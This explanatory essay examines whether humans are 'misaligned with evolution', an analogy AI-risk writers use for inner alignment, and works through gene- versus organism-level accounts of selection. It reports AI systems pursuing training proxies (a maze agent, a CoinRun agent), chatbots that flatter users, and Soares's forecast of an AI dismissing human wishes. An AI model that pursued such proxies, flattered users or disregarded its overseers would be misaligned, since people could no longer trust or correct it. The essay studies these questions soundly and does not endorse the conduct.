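# Whether humans are aligned with evolution's goals, and how the answer depends on choosing the gene or the organism

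## The argument from human evolution and the terms it uses

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often use human evolution as a warning. Natural selection shaped humans by keeping, over many generations, the inherited traits that led to more descendants. Yet people want good food, sex, friends, status and sometimes children. Many use contraception, and some decide never to have children. The writers infer that training an AI system for one thing may likewise produce a system that pursues another. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the match between what a system pursues and what somebody meant it to pursue, so these writers often describe humans as misaligned with evolution.

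Checking that claim requires knowing what evolution selected humans for. Some biologists describe natural selection as favouring genes that spread, others as favouring organisms that survive and reproduce. The two descriptions usually agree on what selection favours, but they can lead to different conclusions about a particular person's life. Writers on AI have switched between them, often without saying so.

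### Natural selection, genes and fitness

Charles Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, and the pups inherit the long legs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts that in 1978 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals of a species differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). Where all three hold, the variants that reproduce better usually become more common, and the cycle repeats. The process needs no breeder, because food shortages, disease and predators are enough to ensure that only some would-be parents succeed.

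An organism is a single living thing, such as one wolf or one woman. Its genome is the complete set of instructions in its cells, carried by DNA. The *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), puts the number of human genes that code for proteins at about 20,000. They lie on 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a child gets one chromosome of each pair from each parent. At many places in the genome, individuals carry different versions of the DNA sequence, which geneticists call alleles. "Gene" is a looser term. In arguments about selection, it means a heritable variant, which parents can pass on and which can differ between individuals. An allele's relative frequency is its share of all the copies at that place in the genome within a population.

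Take 1,000 wolves and suppose, to keep the sums easy, that a single allele lengthens their legs. Each wolf has two copies at that place, so there are 2,000 copies in all. Let 200 of them be the long-leg allele, a relative frequency of 10%. If the wolves mate at random, about 10 wolves carry the allele twice, 180 carry it once and 810 lack it. Now let wolves with two copies leave 1.2 times as many offspring as wolves with none, and wolves with one copy 1.1 times as many. The standard formula for the allele's frequency in the next generation is

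p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²)

where p is the allele's present frequency, q = 1 − p is that of its alternative, and w₂, w₁ and w₀ are the fitnesses of wolves with two, one and no copies. With these numbers p′ is 0.111/1.02, or about 10.9%. As long as w₂ > w₁ > w₀, the allele goes on spreading through the population.

Fitness here means expected reproductive success. Lightning may kill a long-legged pup, but that does not lower the fitness of long-legged wolves, because fitness depends on how such wolves do on average. The figures 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 are the fitnesses of organisms. An allele also has a fitness, which is the average fitness of the wolves its copies are in, counting a wolf twice if it has two copies. This is 1.11 for the long-leg allele and 1.01 for its alternative.

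These figures are relative, so they don't determine how many wolves there will be. If a hard winter cuts the next generation to 500 wolves, there will be 1,000 copies at that place in the genome, of which about 109 will be the long-leg allele. The allele's relative frequency will have risen even though the number of its copies has fallen by nearly half.

### Training, and the two alignment problems

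Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains how they are trained using the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 30,000 numbers, which the network turns into an answer, 0 for dog or 1 for cat. A loss function (or cost function) measures how wrong the answers are on a set of labelled pictures, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The usual method, gradient descent, does this in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the same kind of procedure produces chatbots, using billions of parameters and trillions of words of text. Nobody can tell what the resulting system will do by looking at its parameters.

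The loss function works as a selection criterion, the property by which a process keeps some variants and discards others, whether or not anyone intends it. A goal is an outcome that an agent represents and steers towards. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) builds its vocabulary on a similar distinction. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap, in the paper's example, is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in the bottle only as a result of a human designer's search and does no searching itself.

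Gradient descent is an optimiser by this definition. The network it produces usually need not be one, but training could produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the one it rates best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and the process that trained it the base optimiser. Each has its own objective. Programmers choose the base objective, such as a loss function, but they do not write the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the base optimiser found that performed well in training.

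Outer alignment and inner alignment can fail separately. Outer alignment means that the training criterion matches what the designers want. If they want an assistant that helps people but train it on users' approval, they have an outer alignment problem, because flattery also wins approval. Inner alignment means that the trained system's goals match the training criterion.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate an inner failure with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors or, just as skilfully, for the red objects. In the second case, the agent is pursuing redness as a proxy, meaning something that matched the selection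 criterion in past conditions but may not match it in new ones. Something similar has happened in a real system. *IABIED Book Review*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran to the end and rarely got the coin.

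### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the argument from evolution is short.

1. Evolution selected humans for X.
2. Humans do not pursue X.
3. Training selects AI systems for Y.
4. So the AI systems that result may not pursue Y.

Evolution is the base optimiser, the human brain is the mesa-optimiser, and X is the base objective. The argument is therefore about inner alignment, since designers could choose Y perfectly and still get a system that pursues something else. The step to the fourth line is an analogy, and people who use the argument differ in how much they rely on it. They all need X to mean the same thing in the first two lines.

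Hubinger and colleagues used evolution in 2019 to explain their new terms. They wrote that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for "their inclusive genetic fitness in some environment". Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that selection has built in. Humans also plan, so they can do things new to the evolutionary process, such as building computers. Humans tend not to value evolution's objective, "at least in terms of caring about their alleles' frequency in the population". They can therefore do very badly by that objective when they pursue their own, as they may when they decide not to have children. Within a few sentences, the description of evolution's objective changes from a property of organisms to the frequency of alleles. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof,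 but say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, put far more weight on it in 2022. *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, is a numbered list of Yudkowsky's reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and several of them mention evolution. The simplest version of the argument, in point 16, is that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, so even hard training on an exact and simple loss function does not make a system want what the function measures. Yudkowsky thinks this happened "in the only case we know about" and sees deep theoretical reasons for it to happen again.

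Two other points in the list concern when and why the split comes. Yudkowsky argues that humans departed from "inclusive reproductive fitness" late, in a fast burst of technology that included contraception, and not when they took up farming. Failed predictions correct false beliefs, he says, but nothing corrects a goal that agrees with the loss function on the cases tested and departs from it elsewhere. On this account, that is why human abilities extended to Moon landings while human motives departed from "relative inclusive reproductive fitness". Of the three phrases for X, which look like synonyms, only the last contains the word "relative".

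Nate Soares, also of MIRI, built an essay around the same comparison that year, *A central AI alignment problem*. He writes that selecting apes for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) "doesn't make the resulting humans optimize mentally for IGF". The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They lacked the abstract reasoning to see how either was connected to IGF, so they could not have done it for that reason. Their descendants can see the connection but still eat and have sex for the old reasons. They invent condoms, and would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation. Soares treats the fourth step of the argument as a prediction rather than just a possibility. He expects AI to go through a similar change, a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly carry over to new domains but its good behaviour does not.

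Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's version, two aliens try to guess what evolved humans will want. One expects them to care only about inclusive genetic fitness, and so to eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce offspring. The other expects them to have a collection of drives that merely correlated with fitness. The second alien turns out to be right, as people come to enjoy sucralose, a sweetener without calories, and sex with contraception.

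In the book's online supplement, X becomes "passing on our genes", and the page *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives a reason why selection produces proxies. A squirrel that stored nuts in order to pass on its genes would need to understand winter, eating, mating and how they connect. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any brain could understand this, and an urge to hide nuts worked well enough. On this account, human taste has a similar history, because linking pleasure to sweetness was a smaller step than building in a concept of nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also tends to find whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away, and they suggest that chatbots acquired a drive to flatter their users this way.

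Another page of the supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, answers the objection that many humans do want children. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, making the child immune to disease without changing its personality. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, and conclude that people like having children and families but do not care about "propagating our DNA".

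### What stands in the place of X

These statements do not all refer to the same quantity. The simplest candidate is the survival and reproduction of organisms. Kraus, summarising the book, says evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, and *IABIED Book Review* even explains inclusive genetic fitness as "survival and reproduction". This measure depends on how long a person lives and how many children she has.

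Strictly, inclusive fitness counts an organism's own reproduction and also its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. A childless aunt whose help lets her sister raise three more children has added to her inclusive fitness. This is the textbook meaning of the phrase in Hubinger and colleagues' first sentence on evolution, in Soares and in most of *AGI Ruin*, although AI writers apply "IGF" to genes as well as organisms.

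A third candidate is the relative frequency of genes. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with Jacob Cannell, the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre argues that humans plainly fail to maximise their genes' relative frequency in the next generation, given the opportunities they have. Relative frequency is a share, so if every couple in a population had four children instead of two, the number of children would double but nobody's share would have to change.

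The number of DNA copies, by contrast, would double. Cannell takes evolution's measure to be something like "gene replication count", and the supplement's talk of propagating DNA also suggests copies of a molecule. A child without DNA would count if X is the reproduction of organisms, but would add nothing if X is the number of DNA copies. Judging humanity as a whole by gene replication count, Cannell concludes that humans are one of evolution's great successes in alignment. TekhneMakre had looked at individuals and the relative frequency of their genes, and argued that humans are a failure.

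## Whether natural selection has a goal at all

The argument from evolution starts with the claim that "evolution selected humans for X", which people often shorten to "evolution's goal was X". The shorter phrase can mean three things. It can mean that evolution is an agent with a goal, like a dog breeder who wants a smaller poodle and picks the parents accordingly. It can mean that evolution is a process with a selection criterion, which requires no intention, as when a sieve keeps the stones that are wider than its holes. Or it can mean that evolution tends to increase some quantity, as shaking the sieve increases the average size of the stones left in it.

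Even if natural selection always favours X, it does not follow that X increases, let alone that anything wants X. A chess league that drops its lowest-scoring clubs every year applies the same criterion each season, yet the average score cannot rise because every game shares out exactly one point.

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that evolution has a mind. Biologists do often treat living things as if they were agents, because it helps them understand why a body or behaviour is the way it is. *Concepts of Agency in Biology (Okasha 2023)*, a summary of work by the philosopher Samir Okasha, explains that they normally do this with organisms, and sometimes with genes or groups, rather than with the evolutionary process itself. The idea that selection steadily raises fitness, and so behaves as though it aimed at fitness, is more tempting, and a theorem seems to support it.

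### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, quotes the original wording, on which fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so many readers concluded that the average fitness of a population can only go up. For a population followed one generation at a time, the theorem is

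Δₛw̄ = V / w̄

where w̄ is the population's mean fitness. V is the additive genetic variance in fitness: add up the average effects of the alleles that each individual carries, and V is the variance of those sums across the population. Δₛw̄ is the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changes in allele frequencies alone, supposing that the effect of each allele stays as it was. The division by w̄ belongs to the generation-by-generation version, as *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (2013) notes. Fisher himself had a continuous growth rate in mind, according to *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025), and for that measure the gain at each instant is simply the variance.

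In the wolf example, each copy of the long-leg allele adds 0.1 to a wolf's fitness and the allele has a frequency of 10%, so mean fitness is 1.02. The number of copies per wolf has a variance of 0.18, so V is 0.1² × 0.18, or 0.0018. Dividing by 1.02 gives a predicted gain in mean fitness of about 0.0018. The allele's spread does raise mean fitness by that amount, to about 1.0218.

Here the predicted gain is the whole change, but only because nothing else moved. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the theorem by splitting the total change in mean fitness into two parts. For the wolves, mean fitness is a + bx, where a is the fitness of a wolf with no copies, b is what each copy adds, and x is the average number of copies per wolf. The total change is then

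Δw̄ = bΔx + (Δa + x′Δb)

where x′ is the average number of copies in the next generation. Fisher's theorem is about bΔx only. The bracket takes in everything that alters what an allele is worth, such as the weather, the other genes that it finds itself among, and the spread of the allele itself.

Suppose long legs help a wolf mainly by getting it to a carcass before the others. The more long-legged wolves there are, the less each wolf gets, so assume that each extra percentage point of the allele's frequency lowers every wolf's fitness by 0.005. The long-leg allele spreads exactly as before, and bΔx is still about +0.0018. But the bracket is now about −0.0044, so mean fitness falls from 1.02 to about 1.017. In the next generation, the allele spreads further and mean fitness falls again.

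Baez proves the corresponding result for any number of types whose growth rates depend on each other's numbers. The bracket is zero only in special cases, such as when every type's fitness is constant. Variance in fitness does guarantee that the mix of types changes, though Baez notes that it "may not cause 'progress'". He shows that the variance equals the square of the speed at which the mix changes, given a suitable measure of distance between mixes.

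Frank reports that in 1941 Fisher denied having written about the evolution of mean fitness, and wondered why Sewall Wright kept reading the fundamental theorem, which was Fisher's, as a claim about it. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) finds two laws in Fisher's account: selection adds fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance, and the environment deteriorates at about the same rate, so total fitness changes little. Other species, including prey, are also evolving, and a passage in *Host–parasite coevolution* shows that Fisher thought they were probably a bigger cause of this deterioration than the climate.

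Biologists still disagree about how much Fisher's theorem matters. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, reviews models in which mean fitness reliably increases. These models assume a single place in the genome, random mating, and fitnesses that do not depend on how common each allele is. The result fails when these assumptions are relaxed. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model with two places in the genome in which mean fitness decreases, although nothing except selection favours one allele over another. This happens because offspring inherit new combinations of alleles, and an allele that helped a parent may be harmful in the child's combination. Birch concludes that Fisher's theorem gives no biologically meaningful principle of maximisation, and suggests looking instead, trait by trait, for the conditions under which selection maximises fitness.

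Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, thinks this undersells the theorem. In Gardner's example, which is much like the wolves at the carcass, selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, so selfishness spreads and everyone ends up worse off. Someone who asked what raises an individual's own fitness would predict this correctly, at least when the individuals who affect each other are not relatives, while someone who asked what was good for the population would predict the opposite. Asking about individual fitness therefore helps to find the selection criterion, but it does not restore a quantity that keeps rising.

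### The Price equation

The American scientist George Price, whose 1972 paper worked out what Fisher's theorem meant, also found a more general way of describing evolutionary change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where z is any character that one can put a number on, such as antler size, and Δz̄ is the difference between its average among the offspring and its average among the parents. A parent's fitness w is here its share of the offspring generation divided by its share of the parent generation, so the average w is 1. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the character, is positive when individuals with more of z tend to leave more offspring. This is the selection term. Δz is the difference between a parent and the average of its own offspring, and E(wΔz), the average of w times Δz, is the transmission term.

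If z is the fraction of a wolf's two copies of the gene that are the long-leg allele (1, ½ or 0), the covariance is about 0.0088. The transmission term is zero because a wolf is equally likely to pass on either copy. The two terms add up to the allele's rise from 10% to about 10.9%. If z is leg length instead, and the pups grow up hungry, the transmission term can be negative enough for legs to get shorter on average even though selection favours long ones.

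The equation is always true because it follows from the definitions of w and z. Gardner stresses that it is an identity and not a prediction. To use it on the wolves, one must already know how many pups each wolf had. This generation's covariances also don't determine those of the next, a limitation known as dynamical insufficiency, which *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* also describes. The equation works equally well for every z, including antlers, altruism and the number of freckles, and even for a population on its way to extinction, so it does not identify any one character as the goal of selection.

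Some critics have compared the equation to a footballer saying that his team will win its next match by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but argues that this is the most important thing for a child learning football to know, because it gives the aim of the game. The comparison also shows how little of a goal natural selection has. Fitness determines what counts as winning, as goals do in football, but football also has players who want to win.

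### Sotala's claim that fitness is a measure and not a target

In the LessWrong essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) argues that "evolution selected humans for fitness" is shorthand for a much less unified process. Most peppered moths in England were once light, which hid them from birds. When factory soot blackened some cities, dark moths became harder to see there and spread. After the air cleared, light moths became dominant again. One can describe mean fitness as rising in each period, but the wing color that raised it changed with the amount of soot.

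The moths' case depended on a change in their surroundings, but Sotala also takes two cases from a biology textbook in which selection itself does the damage. In one, some fruit bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take the water and nutrients. Growing a trunk uses a lot of resources, but while trees are rare the benefit outweighs this. Once all the bushes have become trees, they shade one another, and each produces less fruit than the bushes did.

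In the textbook's other case, some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. Once they have killed off their rivals, the toxin is a waste of energy because every survivor is immune, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With no toxin left, the antidote is a waste as well, and bacteria that make neither take over. These bacteria have no protection, so making the toxin becomes an advantage again and the cycle restarts.

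These cases are further evidence that no quantity always rises. Sotala also argues that fitness is the wrong kind of thing to be a target, using the example of an imaginary breeder who has 100 moths and prefers light ones. Colour depends on a gene with a light allele at 60% and a dark allele at 40%, so 36 moths have two light alleles, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark ones. All 36 moths with two light alleles look light enough to breed from. So do 36 of the 48 mixed moths and 8 of the 16 with two dark alleles, perhaps because other genes or the environment also affect colour.

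If every chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the 120 copies of the light allele become 5,400 and the 80 copies of the dark allele become 2,600. Dividing each new count by the old one gives the light allele a fitness of 45 and the dark allele a fitness of 32.5. The light allele's relative frequency rises from 60% to 67.5%.

Sotala finds it odd to describe this as optimising the moths for fitness. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the gap between 45 and 32.5 measures how strongly the breeding favoured it. A breeder who liked dark moths would have produced a higher number for the dark allele. Sotala points out that whatever gets selected ends up with the higher fitness, and that the calculation is the same when birds do the selecting. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) takes a similar view of four standard definitions of fitness: under each, fitness can serve as a measure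 of the intensity of selection, and one can state the basic theory of evolution without the word "fitness".

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. In Gardner's account of the Price equation, the "target of selection" is fitness (w), and a trait like colour is the "character under selection". Sotala uses "target" for what Gardner calls the character.

But the disagreement is also one of substance, as a reply under the essay shows. The commenter objects that selection does not favour traits at random. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived and reproduced better there, and light moths spread elsewhere for the same reason. The breeder chooses a colour first and that choice determines which moths reproduce, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which moths reproduce, and the favoured colour follows from that. The commenter compares this with AlphaGo, a program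 that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. A tactic that wins games early in training may lose them later, once opponents have learned to defend against it, but training rewards winning throughout.

Sotala answers that the bacteria differ from AlphaGo because they are selected first for making a toxin and then for not making it. The equivalent would be rewarding AlphaGo for winning until it won consistently, and then rewarding it for losing.

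I̶t̶ is hard to accept this answer.

The toxin corresponds to a tactic in Go, and winning corresponds to leaving more descendants than the other bacteria. At every stage of the cycle, the bacteria that leave more descendants become more common. Another commenter makes the same point with fur. In a species that moves between cold and warm places, "long if cold, otherwise short" would have been favourable all along, even though selection seems to favour long fur and then short fur. Some animals do have traits that depend on conditions like this.

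Even a breeder's selection criterion can differ from the breeder's goal. A breeder who wants light moths selects the ones that look light. If an allele left a moth's wings dark but gave them a sheen that looked pale under the breeder's lamp, the allele would spread without making the moths any lighter.

The reply succeeds because natural selection can have one criterion even as the traits it favours change. Sotala is still right that the criterion acts only through particular traits, and that a long history of selection for reproduction is no reason to expect a creature to want to reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, since this is close to their own explanation of why squirrels have an urge to hide nuts. Sotala's further conclusions about human motives and AI need separate arguments.

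### Misalignment without a goal on the other side

Partway through *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre changed position and came to think that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no utility function. A utility function assigns a value to each possible outcome, but TekhneMakre means a more demanding version, an "agent-utility function", which ranks long-run futures and guides something that can plan for them. A program that searches for faster chip layouts has no such function. It optimises, since it finds very unusual designs, but it has no preferences about what happens to the world once the chip exists.

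Cannell disagrees. Evolutionary algorithms, which programmers write to breed candidate solutions inside a computer, have an explicit fitness function. Cannell argues that natural selection also moves populations in a definite direction, and that this direction, fitness in the current environment, is its utility function.

The programmed case is weak support because a person chose the function. The toxin-making bacteria are a counterexample to any lasting direction. Their population goes from toxic to immune but not toxic, then to defenceless, and then back to toxic. No quantity that depends only on the population's make-up can rise at every step of a cycle that returns to its starting point. Cannell's qualification, "current", avoids the contradiction, but a standard that changes with each step does not rank possible futures. The trees show the same difficulty, because a planner who cared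 about fruit would have stopped the first tree from growing a trunk.

TekhneMakre distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. An agent is values-misaligned with the agent that made it if it pursues a goal that undermines its maker's goals. Nothing can be values-misaligned with evolution, because evolution is not an agent. An agent is selection-misaligned with the process that produced it if the process selected strongly for X but the agent pursues some Y that does not resemble X, though Y may have been only a proxy for X.

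TekhneMakre concludes that humans are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage, the line of descent from the first living things to modern people. TekhneMakre distinguishes that lineage's evolution from "General Evolution", the tendency of anything that copies itself well to become common, which is too weak to have designed humans. TekhneMakre wonders whether selection-misalignment is what people mean by a failure of inner alignment, and under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, it is. Cannell's argument from the size of the human population is about how well humans score, and it does not depend on whether evolution has a utility function.

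The argument from evolution therefore still works if evolution has no goal. It requires only a selection criterion and a human being who pursues something else. AI developers, unlike evolution, have goals, so an AI system could be misaligned in both of TekhneMakre's senses at once.

Soares also grants that evolution cannot want anything, and that it makes no sense to ask whether it would have preferred many descendants or many copies of a genome. This does not reassure him, because people would not have felt bound by evolution's wishes even if it had clearly wanted them to stick to their genes. He expects that an AI could likewise regard human wishes as too incoherent to amount to clear goals, and as not worth much attention even if they were clear. This is a fair answer to the view that evolution's lack of a goal makes the comparison harmless, but it gives no reason by itself to think that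 an AI would be so indifferent.

Selection-misalignment still has to be measured against some X that was selected for, and TekhneMakre's description of human evolution contains two candidates. In that description, evolution selected for the inclusive genetic fitness of organisms, which meant promoting genes that built organisms good at making those genes more common. X could therefore be the fitness of the organism or the frequency of the gene. "Leaving more descendants" may be a constant criterion, but it doesn't specify whether the organism's or the gene's descendants count.

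## The gene as the unit that selection favours

The biologist George Williams made the case for counting the gene's descendants in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), and Richard Dawkins made it famous ten years later in *The Selfish Gene*. Selection needs many thousands of generations to build an eye or a wing, so whatever it accumulates has to last that long, but neither organisms nor their genotypes do. A genotype is the particular combination of alleles that an organism carries. Dawkins (2018), in *Foxes in the Show*, a foreword to a new edition of Williams's book, singles out a paragraph about Socrates. Williams wrote that Socrates's body and genotype both disappeared when he died. His genes may still be around, but having children could not preserve his genotype, because sexual reproduction destroys genotypes "as surely as death".

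Each egg or sperm gets one chromosome from each of a person's 23 pairs, which allows about 8.4 million combinations. Before an egg or sperm forms, the two chromosomes of each pair also swap pieces, so even single chromosomes don't stay intact. Short stretches of DNA survive better than long ones. If swapping cuts a certain stretch about once in 100 generations, a stretch a hundredth as long will typically stay in one piece for about 10,000 generations. Dawkins joked that his book should have been named after slightly selfish big bits of chromosome and even more selfish little bits. These bits last as sequences copied from one generation to the next. Socrates's own DNA molecules decayed long ago, but copies of some of their sequences may survive.

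Williams argued that, however complex the interactions between genes, swapping one allele for another must have some average effect on fitness in a given population. He was answering critics who questioned how selection could favour one gene at a time when most genes affect many parts of the body and most parts depend on many genes. The long-leg allele's fitness of 1.11 in the wolf example is such an average. It includes carriers that may have had weak hearts and gained nothing from long legs. The other genes in the population are part of an allele's surroundings, much like the climate, and selection favours alleles that do well alongside the genes they usually occur with.

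Dawkins named the two roles, introducing "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* and "vehicle" in 1982. A replicator is anything that is copied and whose nature affects how often it is copied. Genes are the standard case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* presents the concept as a generalisation from them. A vehicle is the body that replicators build and travel in, normally the organism. In a review of Dawkins, the biologist John Maynard Smith distinguished replicators, whose exact structure is copied in reproduction, from vehicles, which are mortal.

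*Units and Levels of Selection* (2008) reports that Dawkins regarded vehicles, such as organisms, as the immediate targets of selection. As vehicles succeed or fail over time, he expected the living world to fill with adaptations that preserve replicators in the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. However, he says in *Replicators and Vehicles* that DNA itself is not "for" anything, whereas wings are obviously for flying and webs for catching insects.

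### Share or number of copies

Cannell and TekhneMakre disagreed about how to measure the success of the genes that selection favours. Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, published in October 2023, measured evolutionary success by something like the number of copies of human genes. TekhneMakre replied that selection promotes only genes that increase their relative frequency. Cannell saw no difference between the two measures. Cannell argued that some genes replicate more than others, so changes that increase a gene's count are more likely to happen, and this gives evolution a clear direction.

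In a population of constant size, gaining share and gaining copies are the same thing. TekhneMakre therefore imagined a gene, A, that changes the size of the population. Carriers of A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy of A in the species makes every organism, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. A gene for greedy hunting might work like this, if greedy wolves eat better than their neighbours but wipe out the deer.

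Suppose that each organism has one parent and inherits that parent's version of the gene. Let p be the relative frequency of A. Non-carriers leave 1.2(1 − 0.4p) offspring each, and carriers leave 1.1 times as many.

| Share of A | Offspring per non-carrier | Offspring per carrier | Average offspring | Share of A in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 10.9% |
| 50% | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 52.4% |
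| 90% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 90.8% |
| 100% | – | 0.79 | 0.79 | 100% |

A's share always rises, because its carriers always leave 10% more offspring than everyone else. Once that share passes about 52%, the average organism leaves less than one offspring and the population starts to shrink. Above about 61%, even carriers average less than one offspring each. From then on, the number of copies of A falls every generation, even though A's share keeps rising. When every organism carries A, each leaves 0.79 offspring on average, and a population of a million shrinks to a single survivor in about 60 generations.

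Gene B does the opposite. Its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but each copy helps everybody reproduce. Let q be the share of B, and suppose that non-carriers leave 0.8(1 + 0.4q) offspring and carriers 0.9 times as many. If every organism carried B, each would leave just over one, and the population would survive. But if even a few non-carriers appear, they leave more offspring than the carriers. B falls from 90% to 89% in one generation and keeps falling, until almost nobody has it and the population shrinks by a fifth each generation. If selection favoured whatever led to the most copies in the long run, B should spread and A should vanish. One commenter on Cannell's essay said that a simulation or convincing argument in which B becomes common would change their mind about relative frequency, but nobody in the thread produced one.

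Williams illustrates the same logic with a fox that flattens the snow by keeping to its own tracks. This makes each trip easier, but it is a by-product of having paws, not what paws evolved for. Dawkins adds that selection could favour broader, snow-flattening paws if the path helped only the fox that made it and its family, but not if it helped foxes in general, since foxes with ordinary paws would then benefit without the disadvantages of broader ones.

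TekhneMakre limited the result to species living in a niche with room for a fixed number of organisms. Where there is room to grow, TekhneMakre thought, selection comes closer to favouring a higher gene count, though only until the niche fills up. This condition seems stricter than necessary, because A spreads in the figures above even though nothing caps the population, which at first grows by up to a fifth per generation. Room to grow means only that a gene with a rising share will usually have a rising count too.

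Another commenter objected to using relative frequency as the measure. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten, but was present in all ten, would get a perfect score. If it then killed the ten, the score would be undefined, because there would be no copies left to take a share of. Someone in the thread replied by asking by what standard extinction counted as a failure. It is a failure for anyone who wanted the species to survive, but the objection assumes that a selection criterion must also be a sensible standard of success, which no law of nature requires.

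Cannell dismissed questions about the exact measure as nitpicks, arguing that humans do well by any reasonable one, but the choice of measure affects that argument. Humans certainly do well by number of copies. Relative frequency, however, cannot measure the success of humanity as a whole, because the shares add up to 100% however many people there are. It can show whether one person's alleles are gaining on another's.

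### Selection between groups

Cannell's better reply was that species are replicators too, because some leave more descendant species than others. Within a species, regional populations only partly interbreed, which slows the spread of harmful genes between them. If gene A ruins the populations it takes over, other populations will outgrow them, so a gene's success within some populations can cause it to fail in the long run.

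This can happen with two separate populations of 1,000, if A starts at 90% in one and 10% in the other. By the figures above, the first falls to about 837 organisms, of which 760 carry A, and the second grows to about 1,164, of which 127 carry it. A's share has risen in each population but fallen from 50% to 44% across the two combined. A's share is still what matters, but it is counted over a wider population. The drop is also temporary, because within 24 generations A passes 52% in the second population too, which then begins to shrink like the first. Groups without A could keep its share down permanently only by replacing the other groups faster than they acquired A themselves.

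TekhneMakre's answer was that this force is real but weak. Nearly all of the selection that shaped humans was among genes within one gene pool, rather than between species or other large groups. Most biologists in the tradition of Williams would agree. Dawkins says that selection between groups is possible in theory but lacks the power to build anything complex. He says eyes let individuals see and sonar lets bats find their way, but no complex organ lets a species do anything. According to The Evolution and Medicine Review, the biologist Boomsma finds the same view in Williams's book and considers it still valid after 50 years. Group selection can shift gene frequencies under very restricted conditions, but it never produces lasting group adaptations that biologists could not explain better as adaptations of the group's members. Species also die out or split far less often than their members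 are born and die, so selection between species has had far fewer chances to work.

As an example of what selection at the larger scale produces, Cannell cites defences against transposons and retroviruses, which are DNA sequences and viruses that insert copies of themselves into a genome. But another commenter gives a simpler explanation for such defences. Some genes get into more than their fair share of offspring, which puts the genes that are not inherited with them at a disadvantage. An allele that suppresses this effect can therefore spread through its own advantage, without competition between groups.

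In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell compares species to companies. Large companies mostly pursue profit, even though most of their new ideas come from competition among their own staff. The comparison fits TekhneMakre's side at least as well. A company that promotes people for outshining their colleagues will fill up with people who are good at that, whether or not it makes the company money. The company may go bankrupt, but only after the promotions have shaped its staff.

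TekhneMakre also suspected Cannell of choosing the criterion after seeing the result. If someone can run a search, pick out its most striking result, and claim that the search was for that all along, then no search can ever produce anything misaligned with it. This concern fairly applies to the size of the human population, which is striking because so few species have anything like it. It does not show that selection between groups had no effect, but relative frequency within a population is much more plausible as the criterion that shaped human bodies and brains.

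### Inherited variant or molecule

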